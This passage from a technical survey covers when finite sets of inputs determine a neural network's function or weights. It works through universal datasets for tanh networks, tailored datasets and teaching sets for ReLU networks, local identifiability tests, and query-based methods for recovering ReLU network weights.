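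The proof has to keep 4m lists apart: the weights of both networks, nearly all of them with both signs, and the list of zeros. These form C(4m, 2) pairs, where C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2. If there are C(4m, 2)(d − 1) + 1 directions, at least one separates every pair, and on that line the argument for a single input applies. With 2^(2m) samples on each line, the universal dataset has

(C(4m, 2)(d − 1) + 1) · 2^(2m)

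inputs. For the earlier example, with d = 5 and m = 10, this is (780 · 4 + 1) · 1,048,576, or about 3.3 billion. Xia and Xu describe the size as substantial and leave its reduction to future research.

### Counting dimensions

A different argument, which uses the finite witness theorem, reduces 3.3 billion to 143. Amir, Gortler and colleagues (2023) proved the theorem in *Neural Injective Functions for Multisets, Measures and Graphs* for another problem, which was to describe an unordered collection of points by feeding each point to the same neurons and adding up each neuron's outputs. For any two different collections, some neuron gives different totals. The theorem shows that one finite set of neurons can distinguish every such pair, provided the number of points in a collection has an upper limit.

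In general, suppose that an unknown z comes from a set of dimension D and that a test x gives the result F(z; x), where F is analytic. Then, for almost every choice of D + 1 tests, any z that gives zero on all of them gives zero on every possible test. These tests are the witnesses, and the same ones work for every z, as a universal dataset requires.

For networks, z is a pair of parameter settings, x is an input, and F is the squared difference between the two networks' outputs. Each setting has P numbers, so the pairs form a set of dimension 2P. Consider the pairs that compute different functions, and feed in one input after another:

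- Before the first input, nothing distinguishes these pairs from pairs with equal functions, and their dimension is 2P.
- For a generic first input, the pairs that agree there satisfy one additional equation, which lowers the dimension to at most 2P − 1.
- Each further generic input adds an equation and removes at least one more dimension. After 2P inputs, the dimension is zero, which can leave separate points.
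- The last input removes these points. Each is a pair of different functions, which agree only on a set of inputs of measure zero. There are at most countably many such pairs, so almost every input distinguishes them all.

This gives 2P + 1 inputs, or 143 for the network with 71 parameters.

We can check the count by comparing dimensions. A list of 143 inputs with five numbers each has 715 numbers. A list is bad if two different networks agree on every input in it. Choosing the pair of networks takes 142 numbers. For a given pair, each input must satisfy one equation, which leaves four of its five numbers free. The bad lists therefore have at most 142 + 143 · 4 = 714 dimensions, one fewer than all lists, so they have measure zero. With 142 inputs, the bound for bad lists and the dimension of all lists are both 710, so the argument no longer works.

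Polynomials don't need the factor 2. A polynomial of degree at most n has n + 1 coefficients and needs only n + 1 samples, because the difference between two such polynomials also has degree at most n. The difference between two networks with ten neurons each is usually a network with twenty, so we have to count the parameters of both.

For ReLU networks, the count fails only at the step where each new input should lower the dimension. Two different hats agree on almost all of the interval from 0 to 1, so a generic input may give no new equation for that pair or for nearby ones, leaving the dimension unchanged. The theorem needs any two different functions to agree only on a lower-dimensional set of inputs, which analytic activations guarantee but ReLU does not.

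The informal count also assumes that equations lower the dimension in an orderly way. This can fail for arbitrary sets, since a continuous curve can fill a square. Nadav Dym and Steven Gortler had already proved a version of the result for sets and functions defined by polynomials, where this cannot happen. Amir and colleagues first extend it to a larger family where this is also impossible, but which still excludes functions such as the sine over the whole line, because it crosses zero infinitely often. They then allow countable unions of sets from this family, which brings in all analytic functions.

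The number 2r + 1 also appears in an earlier result. In 2002, Eduardo Sontag proved that for differential equations that depend analytically on r unknown parameters, 2r + 1 suitable experiments are enough to distinguish any two sets of parameter values that some experiment could distinguish.

### What the theorem covers

Sarangi and colleagues state the 2P + 1 result for every family of functions that is analytic in both inputs and parameters. This includes networks of any depth with activations such as tanh, GELU and SiLU. It also includes stacks of attention layers, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions in a text, as long as the input length is fixed. A network may have several outputs, because summing their squared differences still gives one equation for each input.

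The result holds for all parameter settings, including those with redundant neurons. A network with seven neurons is also a network with ten neurons, three of which have output weight zero. So the 143 inputs work for any tanh network with five input units and at most ten neurons, and the learner only needs to know an upper limit on the width.

A universal dataset also justifies using fixed probes to predict a network's properties. Sarangi and colleagues prove that, if the inputs and parameters are bounded, a second network can approximate any property that depends continuously on the first network's function, using only the first network's outputs at 2P + 1 probes. In practice, researchers use far fewer. In experiments that vary the number of probes, Sarangi and colleagues use 16 to 256, so the theorem does not explain why so few probes work as well as they do.

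Xia and Xu's list is much longer, but they say exactly which inputs to use, whereas the dimension count shows only that almost every list of 143 works. A list drawn at random will work with probability one, but the theorem provides no way to check a particular list.

### How few inputs could be enough

Sarangi and colleagues also show that a guarantee for almost every list cannot use many fewer inputs. Their example is a network with one input neuron, m hidden neurons and sine activation, so P = 3m + 1. For any N ≤ 2P − 2, they find an open set of lists of N inputs where the guarantee fails: each of these lists has two networks that agree on it but compute different functions.

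The proof starts with two networks, one built from the waves sin(t), …, sin(mt) and the other from sin((m + 1)t), …, sin(2mt). With suitable weights, their outputs agree at 4m points in each period, and so at 8m points over two periods. Of these points, Sarangi and colleagues choose 6m = 2P − 2 at which small changes to the two networks' weights can produce any combination of small changes in the differences between their outputs. So if we move the chosen inputs slightly, we can restore the agreement by adjusting the weights slightly. All lists of inputs near the original one therefore fail too, and a random list has a positive chance of being among them.

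For this sine family, 2P − 2 generic inputs are too few and 2P + 1 are enough. Sarangi and colleagues do not claim this for every activation, and tanh may need fewer. The result also doesn't rule out that a shorter, carefully chosen list would work.

For tanh, a universal dataset must nevertheless have at least P inputs when the network has one output. Near a regular setting, different weights always give different functions, so their outputs on a universal dataset must all differ. These outputs depend continuously on the weights, and any continuous map from an open set of 71-number settings to lists of 70 numbers sends at least two settings to the same list. The smallest universal dataset for the example network therefore has between 71 and 143 inputs.

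### When the hidden neurons are visible

The learner needs far fewer inputs if the outputs of the hidden neurons are visible too. This can happen when researchers have a copy of the network and can record what each layer computes. Suppose that y is the known input to a layer and that a neuron's output is z = σ(a·y + b). If σ never takes the same value twice, as is true of tanh, the learner can undo it:

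σ⁻¹(z) = a·y + b.

This equation is linear in a and b. The learner can solve the equations one layer at a time to find all the weights.

In the example network, each hidden neuron has five weights and a bias, so six inputs are enough for the hidden layer. The output layer has ten weights and a constant, so it needs eleven. The same eleven inputs can serve both layers, so the learner needs 11 inputs instead of 143. For networks of any depth, Sarangi and colleagues prove that one more input than the width of the largest layer is enough, counting the input layer. For almost every list of inputs and almost every network, the learner recovers the exact weights. Reordering and sign changes no longer matter, because the learner can see which neuron produced which value.

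Ten inputs would not be enough, because they give only ten equations for the eleven unknowns in the output layer. The exceptions include networks with duplicate hidden neurons. To determine the function of every network without exception, Sarangi and colleagues need P inputs, plus the number of parameters in the largest layer, plus 1. For the example network this is 71 + 60 + 1 = 132, which saves very little.

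ReLU networks have no universal dataset, even when the outputs of their hidden neurons are visible. Neurons that switch on only beyond the samples all output zero at every sample, so the data cannot distinguish them from one another.

Sarangi and colleagues also test whether hidden outputs help in practice. They train a model to predict an image classifier's accuracy from its hidden and final outputs, and compare it with an earlier method that uses only final outputs. Both methods are scored on how well they rank the classifiers by accuracy, with 1 for a perfect match to the true ranking. On classifiers for photographs of house numbers, hidden outputs raise the score from 0.873 to 0.957. On the four other sets of image classifiers, where the earlier method already scores above 0.93, the gain is about 0.01. Predicting this single property is much easier than identifying the function.

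### From the function to the weights

For tanh networks, the final outputs alone also determine the weights. Grohs and Trödler combine the finite witness theorem with the uniqueness theorem for regular tanh networks. The 2P + 1 inputs determine the function, and the function determines the weights up to reordering and sign changes. So if two regular networks of the same architecture agree on almost any list of 143 inputs, their weights are the same apart from these symmetries. Grohs and Trödler say that this follows directly from known results but that, as far as they know, nobody had stated it before.

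The first step works for any analytic activation and any weights, but the second applies only to regular weights and needs a uniqueness theorem for the particular activation. For an analytic activation without such a theorem, the learner can still determine the function from 2P + 1 inputs.

The inputs may also come from any region with an interior, however small. The learner could draw all 143 from a ball with a radius of one millionth, and the outputs would still determine what the network does everywhere else, because the values of an analytic function near one point determine the whole function. This also shows how much the theorem relies on exact real numbers.

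A pair of tanh networks with one neuron each makes the problem concrete:

f(x) = tanh(1000(x − 0.245)) and g(x) = tanh(1000(x − 0.255)).

Each function rises steeply from nearly −1 to nearly 1 between the samples 0.2 and 0.3. At x = 0.25, f is about 0.9999 and g is about −0.9999. Xia and Xu's result implies that any four different inputs distinguish the two, so the eleven samples 0, 0.1, …, 1 are more than enough. But the outputs at these samples never differ by more than about 1.6 · 10^−39, and a computer that stores 16 significant digits records the same eleven numbers for both networks. In practice, a difference that lies between two samples can therefore go undetected in steep tanh networks almost as easily as in ReLU networks.

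Amir and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in networks that process graphs. They checked on 600 graphs whether the networks separated the same nodes as a standard mathematical test. Networks with tanh succeeded on every graph, even with only one number per node, while ReLU networks failed on 17 graphs with one number per node and on 5 with fifty. The tanh networks typically gave values about 0.1 apart to nodes that the test distinguishes, but the smallest distance was about 10^−7. The theory guarantees that such a distance is not zero, but does not determine how large it is.

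The theorem also gives no method for finding the network, since its proof only compares pairs of given networks. The learner has 143 nonlinear equations in 71 unknowns and knows that only one function satisfies them all. Grohs and Trödler prove that two standard iterative methods reach the correct weights from exact outputs, but only if the first guess is already close enough. When the hidden neurons are visible, the equations are linear and the learner can solve them directly.

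## A dataset chosen for one particular network

A universal dataset works for every network of its architecture, so tanh networks don't need separately tailored datasets. ReLU architectures have no universal dataset, so whether a particular ReLU network has a tailored one is a separate question. For almost every ReLU network with one hidden layer, the outputs on some finite list of inputs rule out every other function the architecture can compute. Some networks have no such list, and for deeper networks most of the theory covers only alternatives with nearly the same weights.

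### One neuron and three inputs

The smallest example is a network with one input and one neuron, s·ReLU(ax + b) + c. If its outputs at −1, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 2, the only function of this form that fits is ReLU(x).

Such a function is flat on one side of its kink k and slopes in a straight line on the other. (If a or s is zero it is constant, which does not fit.) We can therefore go through the possible positions of the kink, first for a neuron that is on to the right of k and then for one that is on to the left:

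| Position of the kink | On to the right of k | On to the left of k |
|---|---|---|
| k ≤ −1 | three outputs on one line | three equal outputs |
| −1 < k < 1 | fits if k = 0 | equal outputs at 1 and 2 |
| 1 ≤ k < 2 | equal outputs at −1 and 1 | would need k = 3 |
| k ≥ 2 | three equal outputs | three outputs on one line |

The actual outputs are all different, and they do not lie on one line, since the slope is 1/2 between the first two samples and 1 between the last two. That leaves two cases. If the neuron is on to the left and 1 ≤ k < 2, the flat part has height 2. The line through the first two samples reaches this height only at x = 3, which is outside the range for k, so this case is impossible. If the neuron is on to the right and −1 < k < 1, the flat part has height 0. The line through the other two samples is y = x, which reaches 0 at x = 0, so the kink is at 0 and the function is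 ReLU(x).

ReLU(x − 5) and ReLU(x − 6) are both zero at those same three inputs, so we cannot distinguish them from this data. To recover ReLU(x − 5), we have to move the samples along with the kink, to 4, 6 and 7.

Two samples are never enough to recover the network. If their outputs differ, a neuron that is on at both can produce the line through them, and its kink can be anywhere beyond them on one side. If their outputs are equal, the neuron can be off at both and switch on anywhere beyond them.

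### Many neurons

Xia and Xu prove that tailored datasets exist for larger networks too. Suppose that a ReLU network has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons, that every neuron contributes to the output, and that no two neurons switch on the same hyperplane. Then there is a dataset of

(2m + 2) · m · d

inputs that distinguishes it from every other irreducible network with m neurons. For d = 5 and m = 10, this is 22 · 10 · 5 = 1,100. Weights chosen at random meet the conditions with probability one.

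The samples lie on straight lines. Along each line, the output of a network with ten neurons is piecewise linear with at most ten kinks, because the line crosses each neuron's hyperplane at most once. Xia and Xu choose lines that cross all ten of the target's hyperplanes at different points. The target's output along each line then has eleven straight pieces, and each piece gets two samples.

These 22 samples determine the target on the whole line. Call them t_1 < t_2 < … < t_22, so that the target's k-th kink lies between t_2k and t_(2k+1). Let g be any network with at most ten neurons that agrees with the target at the samples.

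- The target's outputs at t_(2k−1), t_2k and t_(2k+1) do not lie on one line, so g must have a kink between the first and the last of these samples. This gives ten intervals that do not overlap, and g has at most ten kinks, so each interval contains exactly one.
- The same holds for t_2k, t_(2k+1) and t_(2k+2), so g also has exactly one kink between t_2k and t_(2k+2).
- The k-th kink of g therefore lies in both intervals, which means between t_2k and t_(2k+1), the same gap as the target's.

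Therefore, g is straight between the two samples in each piece and lies on the same line as the target there. Its kinks are where neighbouring lines meet, which is also where the target's kinks are. A hat function between two samples would need three more kinks, and g has no neurons left to make them.

The next step is to show that the kinks determine the hyperplanes. There are m·d = 50 lines with ten kinks each, or 500 points. For g to produce ten kinks on every line, each of its hyperplanes must cross every line at one of these points, and so contain 50 of them. Those 50 points are spread over the target's ten hyperplanes, so at least five lie on the same one. Almost every choice of lines puts the points in general position. In five dimensions, five such points determine a hyperplane, so the hyperplane of g is one of the target's.

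Finally, the slopes on the lines show that g and the target bend by the same amount at each hyperplane. Their difference therefore has no kinks, so it is a linear function plus a constant. This difference is zero on lines whose directions span the input space, so it is zero everywhere.

Xia and Xu illustrate the construction with the two-input network ReLU(x_1 + x_2) + ReLU(x_1 − x_2), which takes six samples on each of four lines, 24 in all. One suitable line is x_2 = 1. At x_1 = −3, −2, 0, 0.5, 2 and 3, the outputs are 0, 0, 1, 1.5, 4 and 6. The three pieces are therefore 0, x_1 + 1 and 2x_1, and they meet at x_1 = −1 and x_1 = 1. If the other lines are x_2 = 2, x_2 = 3 and x_1 = 4, the eight kinks are

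(−1, 1), (−2, 2), (−3, 3), (4, −4) and (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3), (4, 4).

The first four points lie on the line x_1 + x_2 = 0, and the last four lie on x_1 − x_2 = 0. Any other straight line contains at most one point from each group, so it cannot produce a kink on all four sampling lines.

This is consistent with the proof that ReLU has no universal dataset. Along the line x_2 = 10, the output of the wedge network ReLU(x_1 + εx_2) + ReLU(x_1 − εx_2) has kinks at x_1 = −10ε and x_1 = 10ε, and the tailored dataset has two samples between them. Their x_1 values must lie between −1 and 1 for ε = 0.1, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for ε = 0.01. A dataset can therefore be tailored to each wedge, but no finite dataset has two samples between the kinks for every ε.

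### How few samples could be enough

Xia and Xu say their number of samples is not optimal, and they leave open what the smallest number is. For d = m = 1, their formula gives four samples, but ReLU(x) needs only three. In November 2026, Grohs and Trödler still cited the theorem as the result on tailored datasets for ReLU and mentioned no smaller number, so the question still appears to be open.

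Counting unknowns gives a lower limit on the number of samples needed. If no sample lies exactly on a kink, a small enough change to the weights does not switch any neuron on or off at the samples. The output at a sample x is then the sum of s_k(a_k·x) + s_k·b_k over the neurons that are on, plus c. This is linear in c and in the products of s_k with b_k and with the entries of a_k. A network with five inputs and ten neurons has 61 such numbers, the same as its number of visible directions. Fewer than 61 samples give fewer than 61 linear equations, so the weights can move in some direction that changes the function but not its outputs at the samples. The smallest tailored dataset that avoids the kinks therefore has between 61 and 1,100 samples.

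### Networks that share a hyperplane

Xia and Xu's condition that the hyperplanes differ is necessary, even for irreducible networks. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of Their Identifiability*, give the absolute value as an example. The function |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) needs two neurons, and both switch at x = 0. Its values on the whole real line determine the weights, but its values on a bounded set do not. For instance,

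2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(10 − x) − 10

equals |x| for every x up to 10. At x = 5 it gives 10 + 5 − 10 = 5, and at x = −3 it gives 0 + 13 − 10 = 3. At x = 20, however, it gives 30. For a dataset that reaches beyond 10 we can replace both tens by a larger number, so |x| has no tailored dataset.

The same replacement works in any network where two neurons switch at the same hyperplane but are active on opposite sides of it. Together they produce one kink and a linear term. One neuron can produce the kink alone, so the other can produce the linear term and switch off somewhere beyond the samples.

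Stock and Gribonval also determine when outputs on a bounded set fix the weights of a network with one hidden layer, up to reordering and scaling. No two neurons may share a hyperplane, and no group of neurons may have vectors s_k·a_k that add up to zero, since such a group can be reversed without changing the function. They leave open whether a finite set is enough and how large it must be. For networks with one output, Xia and Xu's theorem answers both questions. Their samples determine the function, which in turn determines the weights if no group of these vectors adds up to zero.

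### Networks with spare neurons

The proof for 1,100 samples requires the target to use every neuron. If the target needs at least three fewer neurons than the architecture has, no finite dataset identifies it. For any finite dataset, we can find a thin slab that contains no sample and use the three spare neurons to add a hat function there. The new network computes a different function but has the same outputs on the dataset. In an architecture with four neurons, for example, the inputs −1, 1 and 2 no longer identify ReLU(x), because adding a hat between 1 and 2 does not change the outputs at those inputs. Any longer finite list of inputs fails for the same reason.

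Three spare neurons are enough for every target, but often one will do. If inputs can be arbitrarily large, a single neuron can switch on beyond all the samples. On a bounded region, a spare neuron can help to split an existing kink in two. The sum

½·ReLU(x − k + ε) + ½·ReLU(x − k − ε)

equals ReLU(x − k) except within a distance ε of k. Unless a sample lies exactly on the kink, some ε is small enough for the split to go unnoticed.

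When inputs range over the whole space, a neuron is spare only by coincidence, such as when its output weight is exactly zero. On a bounded region, such as pixel values between 0 and 1, a neuron can also be spare because its hyperplane misses the region and it is off throughout, and it stays off when the weights change slightly. If three neurons are off in this way, we can use them to build a hat inside the region. The networks whose function on the region has no tailored dataset therefore include an open set, so a learner cannot dismiss them as exceptions.

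For ReLU with unbounded inputs, the learner must also know the exact number of neurons, whereas an upper limit on the width was enough for tanh. If the target has ten neurons and the learner knows only that it has at most eleven, the learner cannot identify the target from any finite dataset.

If the weights are bounded, a narrow hat is also low, so it has little effect on average. Sarangi and colleagues prove a corresponding result for a fixed target and samples drawn at random from a bounded region. For a network with L layers and P parameters, if the number of samples is proportional to L·P·ln P, then with high probability every network that fits them is close to the target in mean square. The result also covers targets with spare neurons.

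### Teaching sets

Learning theory has studied tailored datasets for decades under the name of teaching sets. The definitions go back to Goldman and Kearns, and Mansouri and Zilles (2022), in *A Labelled Sample Compression Scheme of Size at Most Quadratic*, state them for families of sets, where each example tells the learner whether some element belongs to the target. In the terms used here, they are:

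- A *teaching set* for a function f is a dataset tailored to f, together with its outputs.
- The *teaching dimension* of f is the size of its smallest teaching set.
- The teaching dimension of a family is the largest teaching dimension of any of its members.

Sets in the same family can require very different numbers of examples to teach. Mansouri and Zilles give an example with five elements and thirteen sets, including the empty set and the five single-element sets. One of the elements belongs only to its single-element set, so one example is enough to teach that set. The empty set needs all five examples because each single-element set differs from it in only one element.

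In a ReLU architecture with three neurons, the zero function corresponds to the empty set, and its teaching dimension is infinite because of the hats. The teaching dimension of ReLU(x) among networks with one input and one neuron is 3. In the architecture with five inputs and ten neurons, every network that meets Xia and Xu's conditions has a teaching dimension of at most 1,100, but the teaching dimension of the whole architecture is infinite because of the networks that don't meet them.

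We can locate the kink of ReLU(x) exactly because we see its numerical outputs. In the earlier example of a function that jumps at a threshold, two samples located the threshold to within 0.001. Liu and Zhu (2015), in *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners*, point out that no finite number of samples can locate such a threshold exactly, because it could always lie elsewhere between the two nearest samples. The kink of ReLU(x) also lies between two samples, at −1 and 1, but the outputs at 1 and 2 give the slope, so we can follow the line back to where it reaches zero. If we could see only whether the output was positive, the kink would be as hard to locate as the threshold.

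Liu and Zhu object that the classical definition assumes a learner who keeps every function that fits the examples. Most learning methods choose just one of these functions by a fixed rule, and a teacher who knows the rule needs fewer examples. For instance, a support vector machine puts the threshold as far as possible from the samples on both sides, so two samples on opposite sides of the true threshold, equally far from it, are enough to teach the threshold exactly.

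A similar rule, always choosing the smallest network that fits the data, would deal with spare neurons. Suppose the target has ten neurons and meets Xia and Xu's conditions. Their dataset excludes every other function that ten or fewer neurons can compute, so the learner chooses the target's function even if the architecture allows fourteen. The rule works only because the teacher knows that the target is small. An outsider who applies it to an unknown network may miss neurons whose effects do not appear in the samples.

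In *Undecidability of Learnability*, Caro (2021) proves that no general algorithm can decide whether a given function in a family has a finite teaching set. This is easy to decide for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs. Such a network has a finite teaching set exactly when every neuron contributes and no two neurons share a hyperplane.

### Checking a guess

A tailored dataset can be useful even to an outsider. Constructing it requires knowing the network, but an outsider who has a guess at the network can construct the dataset for that guess.

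Let f be the unknown network and g a candidate with the same architecture. The outsider knows the weights of g, so they can find its hyperplanes, choose a dataset tailored to g and query f on it. If all the outputs match, f and g are the same function, because by definition any network of this architecture that agrees with g on a dataset tailored to g must equal g. If any output differs, the guess is wrong.

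The learner can therefore tell from the outputs whether the dataset is enough to identify the network. If the outputs at −1, 1 and 2 are 0, 1 and 2, the learner can go through the table of kink positions and conclude that the unknown one-neuron network is ReLU(x), without knowing beforehand that the inputs suited it. If the outputs are all 0, the learner can see that many functions fit and that more queries are needed.

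The attacker described by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues, who already has weights that match the data, can use this check for networks with one hidden layer. If the weights meet Xia and Xu's conditions, a known number of further queries, 1,100 in the example with ten neurons, is enough to determine whether they are correct. The check works however the attacker found the weights, though finding such weights without knowing where the kinks are requires adaptive queries.

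The proof depends on the assumption about the architecture, which cannot be checked from the outputs. If f has an eleventh neuron that switches on only far beyond the samples, the conclusion is false even though every output matches.

### Rivals with nearly the same weights

With two or more hidden layers, the counting argument no longer works. The kink of a neuron in a later layer can bend, so a straight line may cross it several times. The architecture can usually produce more kinks on a line than the target has there, so another network could match all of the target's kinks on that line and still have extra ones.

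Stock and Gribonval therefore study a weaker property. A network is locally identifiable from a dataset if the only networks with nearly the same weights and the same outputs on that dataset are rescaled copies of it.

For one hidden layer with d inputs and m neurons, they prove that (d + 1)(m + 1) samples are enough, which is 6 · 11 = 66 for five inputs and ten neurons. A line that crosses all ten hyperplanes passes through eleven regions, and we place six samples in each. The function is linear plus a constant within each region, so six samples determine it. Neighbouring regions differ by the contribution of one neuron, so subtracting one region's function from the other's gives that neuron's weights up to scaling. Five of the 66 samples are superfluous, because there are only 61 unknowns.

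A network can be locally identifiable from a dataset that is not tailored to it. Take two neurons on one input and the samples −2, 1, 2, 4 and 5. The networks

ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 3) and 2·ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(3 − x) − 5

both give the outputs 0, 1, 2, 5 and 7. At x = −3, however, the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. The first network is locally identifiable from the five samples. The sample at −2 determines the constant, those at 1 and 2 determine the first neuron, and those at 4 and 5 determine the second. But this reasoning takes for granted that both neurons are on to the right of their kinks, as they are in every nearby network. In the second network one of them is on to the left. A sixth sample at −3 would put two samples in each straight piece of the first network and exclude every rival.

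### Local identification in deep networks

For deep networks, Stock and Gribonval replace the weights with products along paths. A network with one neuron in each of two hidden layers computes

w_3·ReLU(w_2·ReLU(w_1·x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3.

When both neurons are on, this equals (w_1w_2w_3)x + b_1w_2w_3 + b_2w_3 + b_3. Each term contains a product of weights along a path from the input or a bias to the output. Rescaling a neuron leaves these products unchanged. As long as no neuron switches on or off at a sample, the output there is linear in the products, whatever the network's depth.

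The number of products grows quickly. A network with five inputs, two hidden layers of ten neurons each and one output has 611 paths: 5 · 10 · 10 = 500 from the inputs, 100 from the first layer's biases, 10 from the second layer's biases and one from the output bias. But it has only 181 parameters, or 161 after subtracting one for the scaling of each of the 20 hidden neurons. The products that the network can produce therefore form a curved 161-dimensional surface in a 611-dimensional space.

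Each sample gives a linear equation for the products. An equation that adds information lowers the dimension of the solution set by at least one, so at most 611 samples can add information. If the outputs at all points away from the kinks distinguish the network from its neighbours, then the outputs at finitely many of these points do too. Stock and Gribonval use this to characterize the networks for which such a finite dataset exists. They also construct a network with two hidden layers for which none exists, because even its complete function does not identify it locally, although no two neurons in a layer share the same weights and bias up to a factor.

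This result does not say whether a given dataset is good enough. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues provide a test for that. The linear equations define a flat set of solutions, and the network is locally identifiable if and only if this flat set and the curved surface meet nowhere else near the network's own products. To check this by computer, they replace the surface with its tangent space, which leads to three steps:

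1. For each hidden neuron, hold one outgoing weight fixed, the largest in absolute value. This removes the freedom to rescale and leaves 161 weights in the example.
2. For each sample, compute the derivatives of the output with respect to these weights. The backpropagation algorithm that trains networks does this too.
3. Write the derivatives as the rows of a matrix and compute its rank, which is the number of independent rows.

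If the rank is 161, the network is locally identifiable from the dataset. With one output, reaching this rank takes at least 161 samples. The five samples in the two-neuron example pass the test, since that network has 7 − 2 = 5 free weights and the matrix has rank 5. But another network with very different weights also fits those samples, so passing the test does not prove that a candidate network is the right one.

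If the rank is too low, the next step is to compute the rank of a second matrix, which records which paths are on at each sample and has 611 columns in the example. If the two matrices have the same rank, the network is not locally identifiable, so the dataset cannot determine its weights. The network's owner could then be sure that matching its outputs on these inputs does not prove that someone has recovered the weights. If the second rank is higher, the test is inconclusive. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues leave open how to compute the second rank efficiently when there are very many paths.

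Nearly every architecture contains networks that pass the test on some finite dataset. The test requires a rank of P minus the number of hidden neurons, and Grillo and Montúfar found that this equals the functional dimension, the largest rank that this kind of matrix can reach.

### From local to global

No one seems to have constructed an explicit dataset tailored to a particular deep ReLU network yet, comparable to Xia and Xu's. Grohs and Trödler's November 2026 review of the literature mentions work on recovering these networks from the complete function and by queries, but no such dataset.

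However, we can show that tailored datasets exist if the learner also knows a limit on the size of the weights. Take a deep network whose complete function determines its weights up to reordering and scaling, and which passes the rank test on some finite dataset. Keep adding samples so that they eventually come arbitrarily close to every possible input. Now suppose that, however many samples we add, some network with a different function still fits them all.

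Because the weights are bounded, we can pick a sequence of these rivals whose weights converge. The limit agrees with the target at every sample and therefore, by continuity, at every input, so its weights are the target's, up to reordering and scaling. The rivals thus come arbitrarily close to a copy of the target while agreeing with it on the original dataset. But the copy also passes the rank test, so a rival with a different function can't agree with it on that dataset once their weights are close enough. Finitely many samples must therefore exclude every rival.

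Grillo and Montúfar derive the functional dimension from an open set of identifiable networks, so their results provide networks that meet both conditions in nearly every architecture. The argument gives no limit on the number of samples and does not show where to put them.

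## Finding the right data by asking queries

Almost every ReLU network with one hidden layer has a tailored dataset, but constructing it requires knowing where the network's kinks are. A learner who doesn't know this has to find the kinks by querying the network. Most kinks change the function even far from where they are, so the learner can find them quickly. But some networks have kinks that change the function only right next to them.

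### The cost of searching

Suppose a hat function on the interval from 0 to 1 has a half-width of one millionth and an unknown centre c. Someone who knows c can pick eight samples, two in each of the function's four straight pieces, that identify it among all networks with three neurons. A learner who does not know c must first find an input where the output is not zero. These inputs make up two millionths of the interval, so a learner who queries at random needs 500,000 queries on average to find one, and 2.3 million for a 99 percent chance of finding one.

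Choosing the queries more cleverly helps very little. An output of zero at x shows only that c is at least one millionth away from x, so each such query rules out at most two millionths of the possible positions. Searching an evenly spaced grid takes about 250,000 queries on average and 500,000 in the worst case.

Locating a threshold to the same accuracy takes only 20 queries, because each answer shows which side of the query the threshold is on, so the learner can halve the interval each time. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) explains why halving fails for a hat. The slope is zero at both ends of the interval and almost certainly at the midpoint too, so the learner can't tell which half contains the hat.

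### Why no query budget is enough

Narrower hats take even longer to find, so no fixed number of queries is enough for all of them. To prove this, suppose a learner follows a rule that never takes more than N queries on any network with three neurons, where each query may depend on the earlier answers. We answer every query with zero. These answers determine which inputs the learner picks, and since there are at most N of them, we can place two different hats in a gap between them. Both hats are zero at every one of these inputs, so the learner makes the same queries for both and ends with the same guess, which is wrong for at least one of them.

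For wider networks, we give both hats the same additional neurons and answer each query with those neurons' output. Choosing queries at random does not help the learner either. If we divide the interval into a million slots, N queries can land in at most N of them, so at least one slot has a probability of at most N/1,000,000 of receiving a query. A hat in that slot will probably go unnoticed, and we can make the chance of detection as small as we like by using narrower slots.

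A learner with no limit on its queries can do better. Suppose a network has one input and m neurons, all of which contribute and switch at different points. The learner queries a grid of inputs and keeps refining and extending it. Eventually every straight piece contains two samples, and by Xia and Xu's argument no other function with m neurons then fits the samples. The learner can recognise this from the outputs and stop. The search therefore ends for every such network, but no fixed number of queries is enough for all of them. For a target without a tailored dataset, such as the zero function in an architecture with three neurons, the search never ends.

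Missing a narrow hat adds little to the average error if the weights are bounded, but it can add a lot if they are not. Chen and colleagues scale a narrow bump so that its mean square stays at 1 however narrow it is. The number of queries needed to find the bump still grows in inverse proportion to its width, but a learner that misses it now has a large average error.

### Why most networks are easier

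The hat is hard to find because its slope changes, 1, −2 and 1, add up to exactly zero. If we raise the third output weight from 1 to 1.001, the function has slope 0.001 everywhere to the right of the hat. The learner can now see that the slopes at 0 and 1 differ, and measure the slope at the midpoint to decide which half contains the change. Twenty halvings, with two queries each, narrow the position down to about one millionth.

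An even faster method works for this function. The line on the left is y = 0 and the line on the right is y = 0.001(x − c − ε), where ε is the half-width. They meet at x = c + ε, the right-hand edge of the hat. Two queries near each end of the interval are therefore enough to find this edge, provided that the outputs are exact.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, build a method for recovering entire networks on such searches. It works one layer at a time:

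1. *Find kinks along a line.* The learner queries points on a long line segment and compares the slopes between neighbouring points. Where the slopes differ, it adds more points, and where they are equal, it removes the middle one. The points gather at the kinks. The segments stay far from the origin, because the kinks of different neurons are less crowded there.
2. *Extend each kink to a hyperplane.* The learner looks for the same kink on many short segments nearby and fits a hyperplane through the points it finds.
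3. *Test the hyperplane.* The learner queries around distant points on it. If the function has a kink at all of them, the hyperplane belongs to a first-layer neuron. If the kink has turned away somewhere, it belongs to a later layer.
4. *Read off the first layer.* The hyperplane a·x + b = 0 gives a and b up to a common factor. The size of this factor doesn't matter, because rescaling is a symmetry, but its sign remains open for now.
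5. *Follow the bent kinks.* The learner moves along the kink of a later neuron until it crosses the kink of a neuron it already knows. The bend at the crossing gives the weight between the two neurons.

The earlier example ReLU(ReLU(x_1) − ReLU(x_2) − 1), whose kink bends at x_2 = 0, shows how this works. If w is the unknown weight of ReLU(x_2), the kink follows the line x_1 + w·x_2 = 1 beyond the bend. The learner finds that the kink passes through (2, 1), so 2 + w = 1 and w = −1.

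The same measurement shows on which side of x_2 = 0 the neuron ReLU(x_2) is active. The kink is vertical where x_2 is negative, so x_2 has no influence there and the first-layer neuron must be inactive. In larger networks, several first-layer neurons are active at once, and the learner must combine measurements from several regions to find the signs.

Where the kinks of two neurons in different layers cross, only the later neuron's kink bends. If the neurons are in the same layer, neither kink bends. The learner can also use this to sort the neurons into layers, and so work out the architecture as well as the weights.

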